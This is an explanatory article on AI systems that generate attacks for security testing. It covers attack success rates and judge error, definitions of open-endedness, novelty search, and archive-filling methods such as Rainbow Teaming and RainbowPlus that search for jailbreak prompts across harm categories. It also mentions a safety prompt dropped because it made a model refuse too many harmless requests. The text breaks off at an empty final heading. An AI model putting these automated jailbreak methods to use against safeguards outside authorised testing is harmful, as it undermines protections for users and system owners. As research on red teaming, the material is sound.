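# Open-ended AI systems that generate attacks for security testing, and what bounds their search

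## Security testing with generated attacks

A security test is an attempt to find out how a system fails before an attacker does. The tester gives the system inputs that might break it and compares what happens with what should happen. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a manual for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines testing in much the same way. For a long time people wrote the inputs by hand or used simple programs to produce them at random. AI models now write many of them. Testers ask some of these AI systems to cause one specific failure and others to find any failures they can. The most ambitious of these are meant to be open-ended, which roughly means that they keep producing attacks that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from.

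A security test differs from an attack mainly in having the system owner's permission, since the techniques can be identical. The owner may give permission to a single firm of testers or issue an open invitation. GitHub runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and its terms treat research within the rules as "authorized" conduct under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Owners of AI models were slower to make such promises. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that none of the seven top developers assessed offered outside researchers comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard text that commits organisations adopting it to recognise good-faith AI research as authorised. Permission usually covers only certain systems and actions, which testers call its scope.

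### The parts of a test

Suppose a company has built a model to answer general-knowledge questions and wants to find the ones it gets wrong. The company has a second model write a thousand trivia questions, asks the first model each one once, and checks the answers against an encyclopaedia. The model that answers is the *target*, and the model that writes the questions is the *attacker model*. Each question is an *attack input*, meaning anything a tester gives a target to make it fail, such as a question, a file, a network request or a series of actions. The *judge* decides whether an answer is wrong. In this example the judge is a comparison with the encyclopaedia, but it can also be a person or another AI model. If the judge marks 120 of the thousand answers as wrong, the *attack success rate* is 12%.

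The success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many tries each question got. If a target has a 10% chance of getting any given question wrong, and the tester asks each question ten times and counts a success when at least one answer is wrong, the rate rises to about 65%, even though the target hasn't changed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a mismatch of this kind in a well-known comparison of two attack methods. One method was credited with a success if the best of 392 responses to a prompt succeeded, while the other was judged on a single response. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

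The judge's mistakes distort the rate as well. If α is the true share of failures, the rate that a judge reports is, on average,

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two targets that both fail half the time, with a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each. The judge can still report 0.6 for one target and 0.46 for the other. This happens if it catches 90% of the first target's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its good responses, while the figures for the second are 76% and 16%. The two targets then appear to differ in safety when only the judge's errors differ. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the tester also gives the number of tries and the judge's error rates for each target.

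Failure rates also need careful interpretation when the attacker model learns during the test. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Microsoft Research that uses the result of each attempt to choose the next. It found more failures than a fixed list of prompts did, for every target on which the researchers could compare the two. But if such a system discovers a weakness in medieval history and then asks mostly about that subject, it will report a higher failure rate than ordinary users would encounter. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that their figures describe what the test discovered and do not estimate how often failures occur in use.

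Attacker models are used in two settings. In one, the target is an AI model and the attacks are prompts. A failure is a bad response, and the judge is often another model because no simple rule can determine whether a reply is insulting or dangerous. In the other, the target is ordinary software or a network, and the attacker is an AI agent, a model that can run commands and use tools over many steps. Success can often be judged by a plain fact, such as whether the program crashed or whether the agent reached a file it had no right to read, but the attempt itself can do damage. The two settings overlap when the target is an AI agent with its own tools. CART tests such agents too, using mock tools so that unsafe actions have no real effect.

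### Red teaming, penetration testing and fuzzing

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as its adversary. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term to American war games in which a "blue team" faced an enemy "red team", and then to cybersecurity. NIST's glossary requires that a *red team* be "authorized and organized" to emulate an attacker. The meaning is looser for AI, where people disagree about what it means to "break" a model. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) uses the term for structured exploration of a system's risks by people, by AI or by both. CSET points out that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot prove that none does, a limit that applies in both cybersecurity and AI.

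A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. *CHECK penetration testing*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it to a health check at the doctor's. Scarfone and colleagues divide the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Before any testing starts, the testers settle the rules and get management's approval. During discovery they find out which machines and services exist and which known flaws these might have. In the attack phase they try to exploit the flaws, and each success may open up more of the network, which sends them back to discovery. Reporting continues throughout the other three phases. Much of a tester's skill lies in combining several small weaknesses to gain more access than any one of them would give. Because the attacks are real, they can put a system out of action, a risk that experienced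 testers can reduce but not remove. Several of the definitions in NIST's *penetration testing* entry therefore include the condition that testers work "under specific constraints".

A fuzzer tests a program by feeding it large numbers of automatically generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for failures, without needing a particular adversary in mind. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) traces the name to 1990, when Barton Miller and colleagues fed random characters to 88 UNIX utilities after line noise had caused crashes during remote logins. In *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, Manès, Han and colleagues (2018) use the term "bug oracle" for a program that determines whether a run has violated a security policy, for instance by crashing. They classify fuzzers by how much information they have access to about the target. A black-box fuzzer observes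 only inputs and outputs, a white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internals, and a grey-box fuzzer collects partial information with little overhead, typically which parts of the code an input has reached. Fuzzing is still a standard way to test reliability. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) used it to compare ten Linux utilities with versions that AI agents had written from the manuals. The AI-written versions were typically at least as reliable as the human ones, with fewer memory errors but more hangs.

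### From hand-written tests to agents

Early tests of language models relied on people to think of questions, and they missed a good deal. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers, and the company admitted to "a critical oversight" in its preparations. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) proposed having one language model write the tests for another. An attacker model generates questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers.

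Perez and colleagues used an attacker model to write questions for a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A much smaller model, trained to recognise offensive replies, scored the chatbot's answers. Without any examples to follow, the attacker model produced half a million questions, which drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. To raise the rate, the researchers showed the attacker model questions that had worked before, then trained it on such questions, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward it according to the smaller model's scores. They also penalised it for straying too far from its original way of writing, to stop it from settling on a single question. With the weakest penalty they tried, more than 40% of the questions drew offensive replies, but 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible". With a stronger penalty,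 the questions were about as difficult and varied as those that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset.

The machine-written questions included material missing from the human ones. Of the 100 phrases that most reliably marked an offensive reply, 37 never appeared in the human dataset. Still, Perez and colleagues presented the method as a complement to manual testing, because the attacker model's biases limit the range of questions it generates and the classifier misses some offensive replies.

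Targets also became harder to attack. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, tested several types of model in three sizes at the AI company Anthropic. Models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless were harder to red team at larger sizes, while the other types showed no such trend. Generating questions in bulk works poorly against a resistant target, and later methods search, using each response to decide what to try next. *T-MAP* (2026) traces the move from manual probing to trained attackers, step-by-step refinement and tree search, and then to methods that seek varied as well as successful attacks. By 2026 agents had become both targets and testers. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) reports on AI agents that help carry out the research itself, looking for recurring faults in commercial agents inside sandboxes, closed-off environments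 meant to contain an attack.

### Space, goal and operation

In *Against The Achilles' Heel*, Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 129 papers on attacking and defending generative models and proposed that every automated method for finding attacks is a search with three components. The *state space* is everything the search could try. The *search goal* is what the search is looking for and how to recognise it. The *search operation* is how the search gets from one attempt to the next. They compare this to exploring a graph, a network of points joined by lines. The state space is all the points, the goal is a point with some property, and the operation is the step to a neighbouring point.

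Lin and colleagues drew up the division for language models and related systems, but it fits software testing without much strain.

| Test | Space | Goal | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | All questions in English | An answer that disagrees with the encyclopaedia | Rewrite questions that fooled the target |
| Perez and colleagues | Questions that open a conversation | A reply that the classifier rates as offensive | Sample, imitate earlier successes, or learn from reward |
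| Fuzzing | Files and other program inputs, malformed ones included | A crash or other breach of a security policy | Generate at random, or alter earlier inputs |
| Penetration test by an agent | Series of actions on the authorised systems | Access that the agent should not have | Choose the next action from the last result |

A designer can change one component and keep the others. Perez and colleagues changed only the judge when they rechecked the chatbot's replies to their half million questions for any run of 13 consecutive words from its training data. They found 1,709 replies that leaked such text. Methods also commonly pursue a proxy goal, an easily checked sign that a real success is near, but such a search can produce many attacks that show the sign and few that succeed.

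### Narrow and broad objectives

A search can have a narrow objective, such as "make the target name the wrong capital of Australia", or a broad one, such as "find the kinds of question that the target gets wrong". The search space and the operation may be the same in both cases, but the objective changes what a good search looks like.

A tester with a narrow objective can write the judge in advance, and the search may stop at its first success. Perez and colleagues needed only a simple pattern-matching rule to check whether their chatbot gave out phone numbers, and the rule flagged 3,206 of 100,000 replies. A broad search has no such stopping point. A later success may be worthless if it repeats an earlier one, as the "invisible" questions did, but an attack success rate counts both the same. *T-MAP* observes that most earlier methods looked for a single successful attack and left the wider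 range of a model's weaknesses unexplored. Asking for variety is not enough to fix this. OpenAI noted in 2024 that automated attackers often either repeated known attacks or produced novel ones that did not work. A tester with a broad objective therefore has to ask how much of the range of weaknesses the search has covered, which is much harder to measure than its success rate.

Testing also depends on what counts as a failure. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) compares searching for a precisely known fault to finding a needle in a haystack. In the broader task, the haystack holds many kinds of needle, and testers must recognise the one they want from a vague description. Perez and colleagues faced this problem when they looked for groups of people whom their chatbot discussed more offensively than others. They had the attacker model generate 10,000 group names instead of listing the groups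 themselves, to reach groups that nobody had thought of. The search found large differences between groups, and the generated names also included entries such as gnomes and people who like brunch. But the classifier used to assess the replies still detected only offensive language, so a chatbot that was polite to everyone but gave some groups worse advice would have passed.

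## What makes a search open-ended

AI researchers used "open-ended" for years without agreeing on what it meant. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) noted that more than 200 machine-learning papers from 2022 used the term "open-ended learning", but found that very few papers on the subject tried to define it. The definition matters for security testing because a tester presumably expects an open-ended system to keep finding new weaknesses long after a fixed list of tests would have run out. Whether it will depends on what the definition requires to stay new, and to whom it must be new.

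### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of open-endedness that can be checked. A system is open-ended for an observer if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable for that observer. In a security test, the artifacts would be attack inputs. The observer uses the artifacts seen so far to build a statistical model that predicts later ones. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how badly the observer, having seen the artifacts up to time t, predicts the artifact at a later time T, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is that loss averaged over any randomness in the system.

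Novelty means that

for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words: if the observer stops learning at any moment, then after any later artifact there will always come another that is harder still to predict. Learnability means that

for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

That is, the more of the sequence an observer has seen, the better the observer predicts any given artifact that is still to come.

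Suppose a system writes trivia questions, and an observer who has read t questions has an expected loss of T − t when predicting question T. After reading 10 questions, the observer has a loss of 10 on question 20 and 20 on question 30, so the questions are novel. After reading 15, the observer's loss on question 20 falls to 5, so they are also learnable. If the loss were 1 + 1/t, reading more would still reduce it, but all future questions would be equally hard to predict, so the system would be learnable without being novel. If the loss were T, later questions would be harder to predict, but reading more would not help, so the system would not be learnable.

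Hughes and colleagues use a television to illustrate the two ways a system can fail to be open-ended. Random static is learnable at first, but it stops being novel once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise, even though no two frames are alike. If someone keeps switching the television to random channels, each with its own arbitrary distribution, the observer may keep seeing new things, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

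Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft may be open-ended for an engineering student. It would not be for a mouse, which would find the designs new but learn nothing from them, or for an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace, which would understand them without surprise. The observer's loss also determines which differences count. A tester who tries to predict which rule an attack will break can ignore a change of wording, while one who tries to predict the exact words cannot. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the loss before knowing anything about the system, since otherwise an observer could discard the real artifacts and judge invented ones.

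The definition is strict because learnability requires the observer's predictions to improve with every additional artifact. Hughes and colleagues also suggest a weaker version, in which the loss only has to be unlikely to rise as the observer sees more artifacts. They propose several ways to measure open-endedness, such as asking people to judge novelty and learnability, or training a model on the artifacts as they arrive and tracking its errors.

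### Evolution and endless sequences

The idea of open-endedness is older than current AI. It gained prominence in artificial life, which studies lifelike processes in software and elsewhere, and was modeled on biological evolution. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) describes evolution as "effectively open-ended" on geological timescales because the number of possible organisms is so large.

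Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, divide open-ended evolution into four overlapping kinds. Evolution may keep producing interesting new entities and interactions, or keep improving the capacity to evolve. It may also produce major transitions, in which separate entities join into a larger one that reproduces as a whole, or new meanings, as when the keywords that describe a branch of technology shift over time. Packard and colleagues specify "interesting" because one simple simulation they discuss endlessly produces new entities that are statistically very much the same. They concede that the word is vague and subjective.

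Their overview also distinguishes exploration in machine learning, which searches a space of fixed size, from evolution, which enlarges the space as it goes. Researchers often imitate evolution by defining a very large space and starting the system in a small part of it, but the system's behaviour is open-ended only until it reaches the limits of that space. *TerraLingua* (2026) points out a similar problem with measurement. Most definitions require researchers to choose the dimensions of analysis in advance, yet open-ended systems produce novelty along dimensions that nobody can fully foresee. For example, a tester who classifies attacks by subject and writing style may miss one that is new only in the order of its requests.

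Sigaud and colleagues set out to find the one property that all open-ended processes share. In their definition, an observer considers a process open-ended if, after any time t, it will eventually produce something new to that observer. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, summarise this view as continuous exploration of a vast and changing space "without explicit end goals", but the formal definition doesn't require the absence of a goal, only that new things keep appearing. The process must therefore produce infinitely many distinct things, because however many it has produced, another must follow. A process with a finite set of possible outputs cannot qualify.

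Many dull processes can count as open-ended. For example, a system that sets itself the task of counting to 1, then to 2, then to 3 is open-ended for an observer who accepts every larger number as new. Sigaud and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest either a more demanding observer or a process that invents new spaces of goals as well as new goals. Hughes and colleagues' definition excludes the counting system for any observer who has grasped the rule, because that observer can predict every later number.

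*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) also excludes processes that are endless only in a trivial sense. It requires that better performance keep depending on new information about the environment, at a rate that does not shrink to zero. Neither unlimited rewards nor an infinite set of actions is enough, so a search through prompts is not open-ended just because English allows an unlimited number of them.

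### Searching without an objective

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, showed that an open-ended search can be better at finding a particular thing than a search that aims for it. They explain that rewarding progress towards a goal can lead a search into a dead end, a problem they call deception. For example, someone whose fingers are stuck in a woven finger trap has to push them together to get free, though this seems to make matters worse. A search that rewards only outward movement will never find this solution, because it doesn't reward the stepping stones, the intermediate results that lead to the goal without resembling it. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that more ambitious objectives provide less informative guidance.

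Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, rewards only behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ to μₖ are the most similar behaviours among the current candidates and a stored record of earlier novel ones. Candidates in sparsely visited regions score highly and become the starting points for further variation. The designer has to decide what counts as a behaviour and how to measure the distance between two of them.

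In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm altered the neural networks that controlled simulated robots in a maze with dead ends close to the exit. Only the reward changed between the two versions of the search. A search that rewarded robots for finishing near the exit solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search, which rewarded robots for finishing where no robot had finished before, solved it in 39 of 40. Selecting robots at random solved it in 4, so rewarding closeness to the exit was no better than random selection in this maze. In a second experiment, with a two-legged robot, novelty search produced gaits that covered 4.0 metres on average, against 2.9 for a search that rewarded distance.

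Novelty search lost most of its advantage when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls. It then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and the goal-directed search in 2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Robots could now reach new places by wandering into the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. The results also depended on how the researchers described behaviour. When they recorded only a robot's distance from the exit, they treated parts of the maze that were far apart as the same place, and novelty search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. Dividing the maze into a coarse grid did much less harm, and the search still solved it consistently even with four squares.

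An attacker model's objective is deceptive whenever the judge rewards signs of partial success that lead nowhere. But a search over prompts also resembles the maze without outer walls, because the model can always write another harmless sentence that nobody has written before, so novelty alone is a poor guide for security testing. Lehman and Stanley mention that a search could reward novelty and progress together, which is closer to what the archive-filling methods for attacks do.

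### Five kinds of search

If a random fuzzer draws every file from one fixed distribution, its files are not novel in Hughes and colleagues' sense, even though it hardly ever produces the same file twice. As with the television showing static, an observer can learn the distribution, but after that every later file has the same expected loss. The fuzzer's output would be novel but not learnable only if somebody kept replacing its generator with an unrelated one. Grey-box fuzzers, which build on inputs that reached new parts of the code, have a better claim to being open-ended. An observer who follows the code reached can learn from earlier inputs and still be surprised by later ones, until the fuzzer stops reaching new code.

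A search for one named failure, such as getting a model to name the wrong capital of Australia, may begin with varied attempts that an observer can learn from. It stops producing anything new once it ends at its first success or settles on a single trick, as Perez and colleagues' attacker model did with its "invisible" questions. The fixed objective alone does not explain this loss of novelty. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, also had a single aim, to win, yet Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended for human experts because it kept finding strategies that surprised them and they improved by studying its play. AlphaGo trained against itself, so its opponent improved along with it and kept giving it new problems, which an unchanging target with one known weakness does not do.

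Other searches fill a fixed grid of categories. The best-known example is Rainbow Teaming, which uses a language model to vary earlier prompts until it has a strong attack for each category. Its original paper is subtitled "Open-Ended Generation of Diverse Adversarial Prompts", and Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, also presents it as part of a programme of work drawn from open-endedness. Both conditions can hold while the grid is filling up. New categories bring surprises, and each prompt is a variation on an earlier one, which helps an observer predict it. But if the grid has ten rows and ten columns, an observer who notes only which cells are occupied will see at most 100 new things. Once the grid is full, the search can only replace attacks with stronger ones. An observer who reads the prompts may keep finding new things for longer, if the replacements differ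 in more than wording.

A search has the best prospects of staying open-ended when an attacker and a defender keep adapting to each other, since each improvement by one creates a new problem for the other. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes a related arrangement, in which a population of models and a population of tasks evolve together with "no predetermined endpoint". But a search with no planned end can still stop producing novelty. Lehman and Stanley list three common ways such arms races fail. The two sides may settle into a mediocre stalemate, one may get so far ahead that the other can no longer learn, or they may go round in circles. For example, a defender might fix weakness A, then fix B in a way that reopens A, and so on. An observer who has watched one full cycle can predict the next, so the search is no longer producing anything new.

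Learnability can also fail in such a contest. At some point an average Go player can no longer learn from a superhuman program's moves, and a security team could similarly become unable to learn from a very strong attacker model. An open-ended contest can also miss easy weaknesses. Hughes and colleagues cite researchers who searched for ways to beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and found winning strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. Years of increasingly sophisticated attacks could likewise leave a simple security hole undiscovered.

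Telling an agent to find any weakness it can does not guarantee that its search meets either condition, because the agent may just look for the flaws it knows best. Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for an observer who can model that data, since the observer will eventually have nothing left to learn. They said a model might escape this limit by recombining ideas in its context (the text it is working with) if something outside the model could check the results. A security agent often has such a check, because it can see whether a program crashed or a file opened. The target's responses also give it information that was missing from its training data.

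Novelty can last as long as the target has unfamiliar weaknesses that the agent can reach, and it can resume whenever the owner changes the software. A small, stable network will run out of these weaknesses sooner than a large one. The findings are learnable if each one helps the tester anticipate others. Working attacks that nobody on the team can understand don't meet this condition, even if they are new.

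### Degrees of open-endedness

Some of the best-known systems described as open-ended run out of novelty. AdA, a DeepMind agent, trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. According to Hughes and colleagues, its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, and with ten times the computing power it would almost certainly stop being open-ended. POET, which evolves terrains along with the agents that must cross them, will plateau once its agents can handle every terrain its settings allow. A grid of a hundred attack categories is tiny by comparison. If "open-ended" means producing novelty forever, none of these systems qualifies, and probably no system with limited time and hardware does.

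One answer is that open-endedness comes in degrees. Hughes and colleagues call a system infinitely open-ended if it meets both conditions over any length of time, and finitely open-ended if it meets them up to some horizon, which for AdA is about one month. Sheth and colleagues adopt the same definition and describe a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents, with models that have added memory and agents that modify themselves in between. They discuss AI systems in general and do not mention full grids, but the idea extends to them easily. A fixed list of prompts would be at the static end, and a search that fills a grid would be further along for as long as it keeps finding attacks for empty cells.

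Treating open-endedness as a continuum is reasonable, but it makes the label "open-ended" alone much less informative. The continuum has no scale, and almost any system that produces some variety could fall somewhere on it. A claim that a search is open-ended can be tested only if the search's designers specify the observer, which differences count as new, and how long the novelty lasted.

Sigaud and colleagues suggest plotting the number of new things a system has found against time. If the curve approaches a fixed limit, the system is not open-ended, but continued growth, even if it keeps slowing, suggests that it is. A short test can make a bounded search look open-ended. If a search hits the cells of a 100-cell grid at random, its first 20 attempts will reach about 18 different cells, which looks like steady discovery. After 500 attempts it will have reached about 99, and the curve will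 be nearly flat. The tester still has to find out whether the attacker model has stopped producing new kinds of attack or whether the grid has no cells in which to record them.

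## Filling an archive with varied attacks

Quality-diversity search looks for many good solutions that differ from one another, and it keeps the best one of each kind in a store called an archive.

The designer has to supply two functions. The *fitness function* f gives each candidate x a score for quality, and the *feature descriptor* d assigns it to a kind. In a security test, f might measure how badly a prompt makes the target fail, while d records the prompt's subject and style. For every kind z, the search tries to find

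the x with the highest f(x) among all x for which d(x) = z.

In quality-diversity search, each attack competes only with others on the same subject and in the same style, so a mediocre attack stays in the archive if the search has found nothing better of its kind. An ordinary optimiser would look for the single highest-scoring attack.

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, does this with a grid. Each cell stands for one combination of features and holds at most one candidate, the "elite". After placing some starting candidates, the algorithm repeatedly chooses one from the archive at random, changes it slightly, and evaluates the result to find its cell and score. If the cell is empty or the new candidate outscores the elite there, the new candidate takes the cell. Suppose one cell holds a candidate with a score of 0.6 and the cell beside it is empty. The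 algorithm discards a new candidate with a score of 0.5 if it belongs in the first cell but keeps it if it belongs in the second, where it can become the parent of something better. In this way, the method uses the stepping stones that Lehman and Stanley described. The cycle isn't specific to attacks. *DéjàQ* (2026), for example, uses it to build a stock of hard but solvable problems for training a language model.

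### One cycle with trivia questions

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, adapted MAP-Elites to prompts. They were mainly interested in unsafe responses but also used the method to look for trivia questions that a small language model gets wrong. The archive for this trial had 400 slots, one for each combination of ten topics, four question words (who, what, where and when) and ten ranges of length between 24 and 96 characters. The search started from 256 questions in a public trivia dataset and ran for 1,000 iterations.

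Suppose the archive already holds a question about who wrote a certain novel, and the system picks it as a parent. The system also picks a target cell, favoring cells that don't yet hold a good question. Here it picks an empty cell for questions about the arts that begin with "what" and are about 55 characters long. An attacker model rewrites the parent once for each feature, changing the topic, then the question word, then the length. The result might be a question about the name of the ship in *Moby-Dick*, which the search actually produced. If its wording were too close to the parent's, the system would drop it at this point.

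The target, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, now answers the question, as does a 70-billion-parameter version that serves as an "oracle". The target answers "USS Enterprise" and the oracle "Pequod". A judge model decides whether the question is factual and whether the oracle's answer is better. Both are true here, so the question enters the archive with a fitness of 1. If the target had answered correctly, the question would have failed as an attack, but the system would still have stored it, with a fitness of 0.1, because the cell was empty. A later cycle could then have turned it into a question that works.

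The judge in this trial has no answer key. If both models give the same wrong answer, the question gets no credit, so the search mostly finds mistakes that the larger model does not make.

Samvelyan and colleagues compared the method, which reuses earlier finds, with a version that wrote every question from scratch. The search filled 97% of the archive with reuse and 90% without, and most of the cells left empty without reuse were for short questions. Mean fitness was 0.91 with reuse and 0.79 without. A stored question scores either 1 or 0.1, so if those means cover the occupied cells, the target got the question wrong in about 90% of those cells with reuse and about 77% without. Reuse therefore seems to have improved the quality of the archive more than it increased the number of cells filled.

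### How Rainbow Teaming differs from MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites changes a candidate and then determines which cell it belongs in, whereas Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell first and has the attacker model write a prompt for it. This removes the need for a classifier, which might sort prompts wrongly, and keeps the search from neglecting categories that the attacker model rarely produces unless asked. The drawback is that a cell labelled "geography" holds whatever the attacker model wrote when asked for geography, even if the prompt is about something else.

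In the safety experiments, a judge model decides whether a new prompt replaces the old one. It reads the target's responses to both and picks the more harmful, by majority vote over several readings. The researchers also tried comparing scores from Llama Guard, a classifier that detects unsafe text, but these soon reached their maximum of 1, and the archive hardly changed after that. Llama Guard rated the finished prompts as more successful than those from the pairwise version, while GPT-4 rated them as less successful, probably because the search had overfitted to Llama Guard.

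### Results against the models of 2024

The main experiment used two features with ten values each. Risk category is the kind of harm, such as fraud, and attack style is the manner of asking, such as slang. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rewrote the prompts and acted as judge. The researchers ran the search three times against each of several small models, with 2,000 iterations per run. As measured by GPT-4, about 92% of the prompts in the finished archives drew unsafe responses from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% did from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

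These percentages describe the prompts the archive kept. The search worked in batches of at least 16, so it must have generated at least 32,000 candidates to fill 100 cells. Perez and colleagues' 3.7% was a share of all the questions their attacker model generated, so it can't be compared with these percentages.

Measured success rates also depend on who is judging. Four of the researchers labelled 100 responses and found 70% unsafe, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard. Pairs of human judges agreed 83% of the time, and humans agreed with GPT-4 81% of the time and with Llama Guard 78%, so the researchers accepted the models as substitutes. The target's instructions mattered more than the choice of judge. When the researchers restored the standing safety instructions that Meta had originally supplied with Llama 2, the success rate fell from 92% to 51%, as judged by GPT-4. Meta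 had dropped those instructions because they made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

The archives were partly specific to their targets. Prompts found against one model succeeded about half as often, on average, against another, but the rate ranged from 1% to 93% depending on the pair. Prompts generally worked better when moved from a safer model to a less safe one than the other way round.

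The categories in a 10-by-10 grid overlap, so filling it does not guarantee 100 different attacks. A single prompt that works well can fill many cells with small changes. The filter that drops rewrites too similar to their parents is meant to prevent this. The researchers tested what happens without it, measuring repetition by self-BLEU, which rises as the prompts in a set share more runs of words.

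| | Success rate | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Without the filter | 0.99 | 0.79 |

The filter rejected about 24% of the rewritten prompts. Without it, the success rate was higher, but the archive was worse for a tester who wants to know how many different ways the target can fail. The filter compares each prompt only with its own parent, so two prompts with different parents can still be near copies of each other.

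A third trial searched for prompts that made models write insecure code or help with cyberattacks. The two features were the tactic, taken from ten categories in a catalogue kept by the organisation MITRE, and the length of the prompt. An automatic judge gave the archives a success rate of 1.00 for all four targets, as might be expected, since the search used the same judging procedure to decide which prompts to keep. Human experts who checked one run put the rate at 0.94 and 0.92 for the two smaller targets and at 0.80 for the two larger ones. The prompts are also less varied than 100 filled cells suggest, because the ten cells for each tactic differ only in prompt length.

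### Retraining on the archive

An archive of working attacks can also be used to train a model to resist them. Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives against Llama 2-chat 7B, containing 1,500 prompts in total. They had a larger Llama 2 model write safe refusals to the prompts in 12 of the archives, then trained the target on these prompts and refusals. On the 300 prompts in the other three archives, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. The success rate of PAIR, a different attack method, fell from 14% to zero. The model's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge each dropped by less than one percentage point.

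The researchers then ran the whole search again on the retrained model, and it reached a success rate of 39%. This was much lower than the original 92%, but more than a hundred times the 0.3% measured on held-out prompts. The held-out prompts resembled the training examples because the same method had generated them against the model before retraining. A new search could look for weaknesses the training had missed. An owner who tests a retrained model only with attacks saved from before retraining will therefore overestimate its safety. The researchers expected further rounds of searching and retraining to lower the rate more, but did not test this.

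According to Samvelyan's thesis, Meta used the method to evaluate and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models. One of these models is also among the targets against which about 92% of the prompts in the paper succeeded.

Its designers acknowledged that the method is limited because people fix the features and categories before the search begins, and because the number of prompts cannot exceed the number of cells. A run also took around two days on a large cluster, a computing requirement that the designers regard as some protection against misuse.

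### Several attacks in each cell

The cap on the number of prompts was the easier limit to remove. Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025), in *RainbowPlus*, let each cell hold any number of prompts. A judge model estimates the probability f(x) that the target's response to a prompt x is unsafe, and the prompt joins its cell whenever

f(x) > 0.6.

The archive can add new prompts without removing old ones. Each prompt gets its own score, so the judge no longer has to compare every new prompt with those already stored, and it can score a whole batch at once.

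The search produced 10,418 unique prompts against the model Ministral-8B, compared with 100 from a rerun of Rainbow Teaming. Against three other targets, it produced between about 6,400 and 8,100. It rewrote prompts 20 times in each of 1,000 iterations, so it kept roughly half of the prompts it generated against Ministral-8B.

Those thousands of prompts do not necessarily add variety. Dang and colleagues report a diversity score of 0.84, the same as for their rerun of Rainbow Teaming, but they computed it on a reduced archive with only the best prompt from each cell, because comparing all the prompts with one another would have taken too long. Their best-known success rate, 95.55% against Ministral-8B, also comes from the reduced archive. The full archive reached 87.39% on the same starting dataset. A cell can therefore hold many working prompts, but it is unclear how many of them are variations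 on one idea.

The comparison may also overstate the newer method's advantage. In the rerun, Rainbow Teaming's success rate was 54.36% against Ministral-8B and as low as 3% against Gemma-2-9b, far below its 2024 results. The rerun had different targets, was half as long, and used an attacker model with 3 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. RainbowPlus also returns to the plain scores that Rainbow Teaming avoided. A small version of Llama Guard guides the search and a larger version measures the outcome, so quirks the two versions share would raise the measured success rate.

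RainbowPlus was less successful against more recent commercial models. In a separate test with 400 standard harmful requests, its attack success rate averaged 81.1% over 12 models but was only 29% on GPT-4o Mini and 6% on GPT-4.1 Nano. A rival method reached 20.5% on GPT-4.1 Nano. Dang and colleagues acknowledge the remaining limit that people must still define the archive's dimensions by hand, so the archive has no cell for a type of harm they leave out.

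### Finer grids, and agents as targets

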